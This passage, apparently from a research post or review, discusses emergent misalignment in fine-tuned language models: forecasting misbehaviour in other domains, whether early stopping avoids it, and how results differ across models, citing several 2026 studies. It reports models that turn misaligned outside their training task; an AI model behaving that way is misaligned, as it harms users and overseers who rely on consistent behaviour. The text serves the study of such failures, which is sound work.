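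This method needs the fine-tuned model and results from earlier runs, but it can reduce testing from several domains to one. The curved relationship might also help explain a disagreement about early stopping. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping early usually avoided emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues were less optimistic, because their model was still improving at its coding task when misalignment appeared. In the example above, misbehaviour in the other domain stays rare until the trained behaviour is common, so stopping early could help a lot in one run but sacrifice much of the task performance in another.

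Results also vary greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with the same misalignment rate on the eight standard questions could misbehave in different ways, so even an accurate forecast of that rate would not be enough to predict how a model will misbehave.
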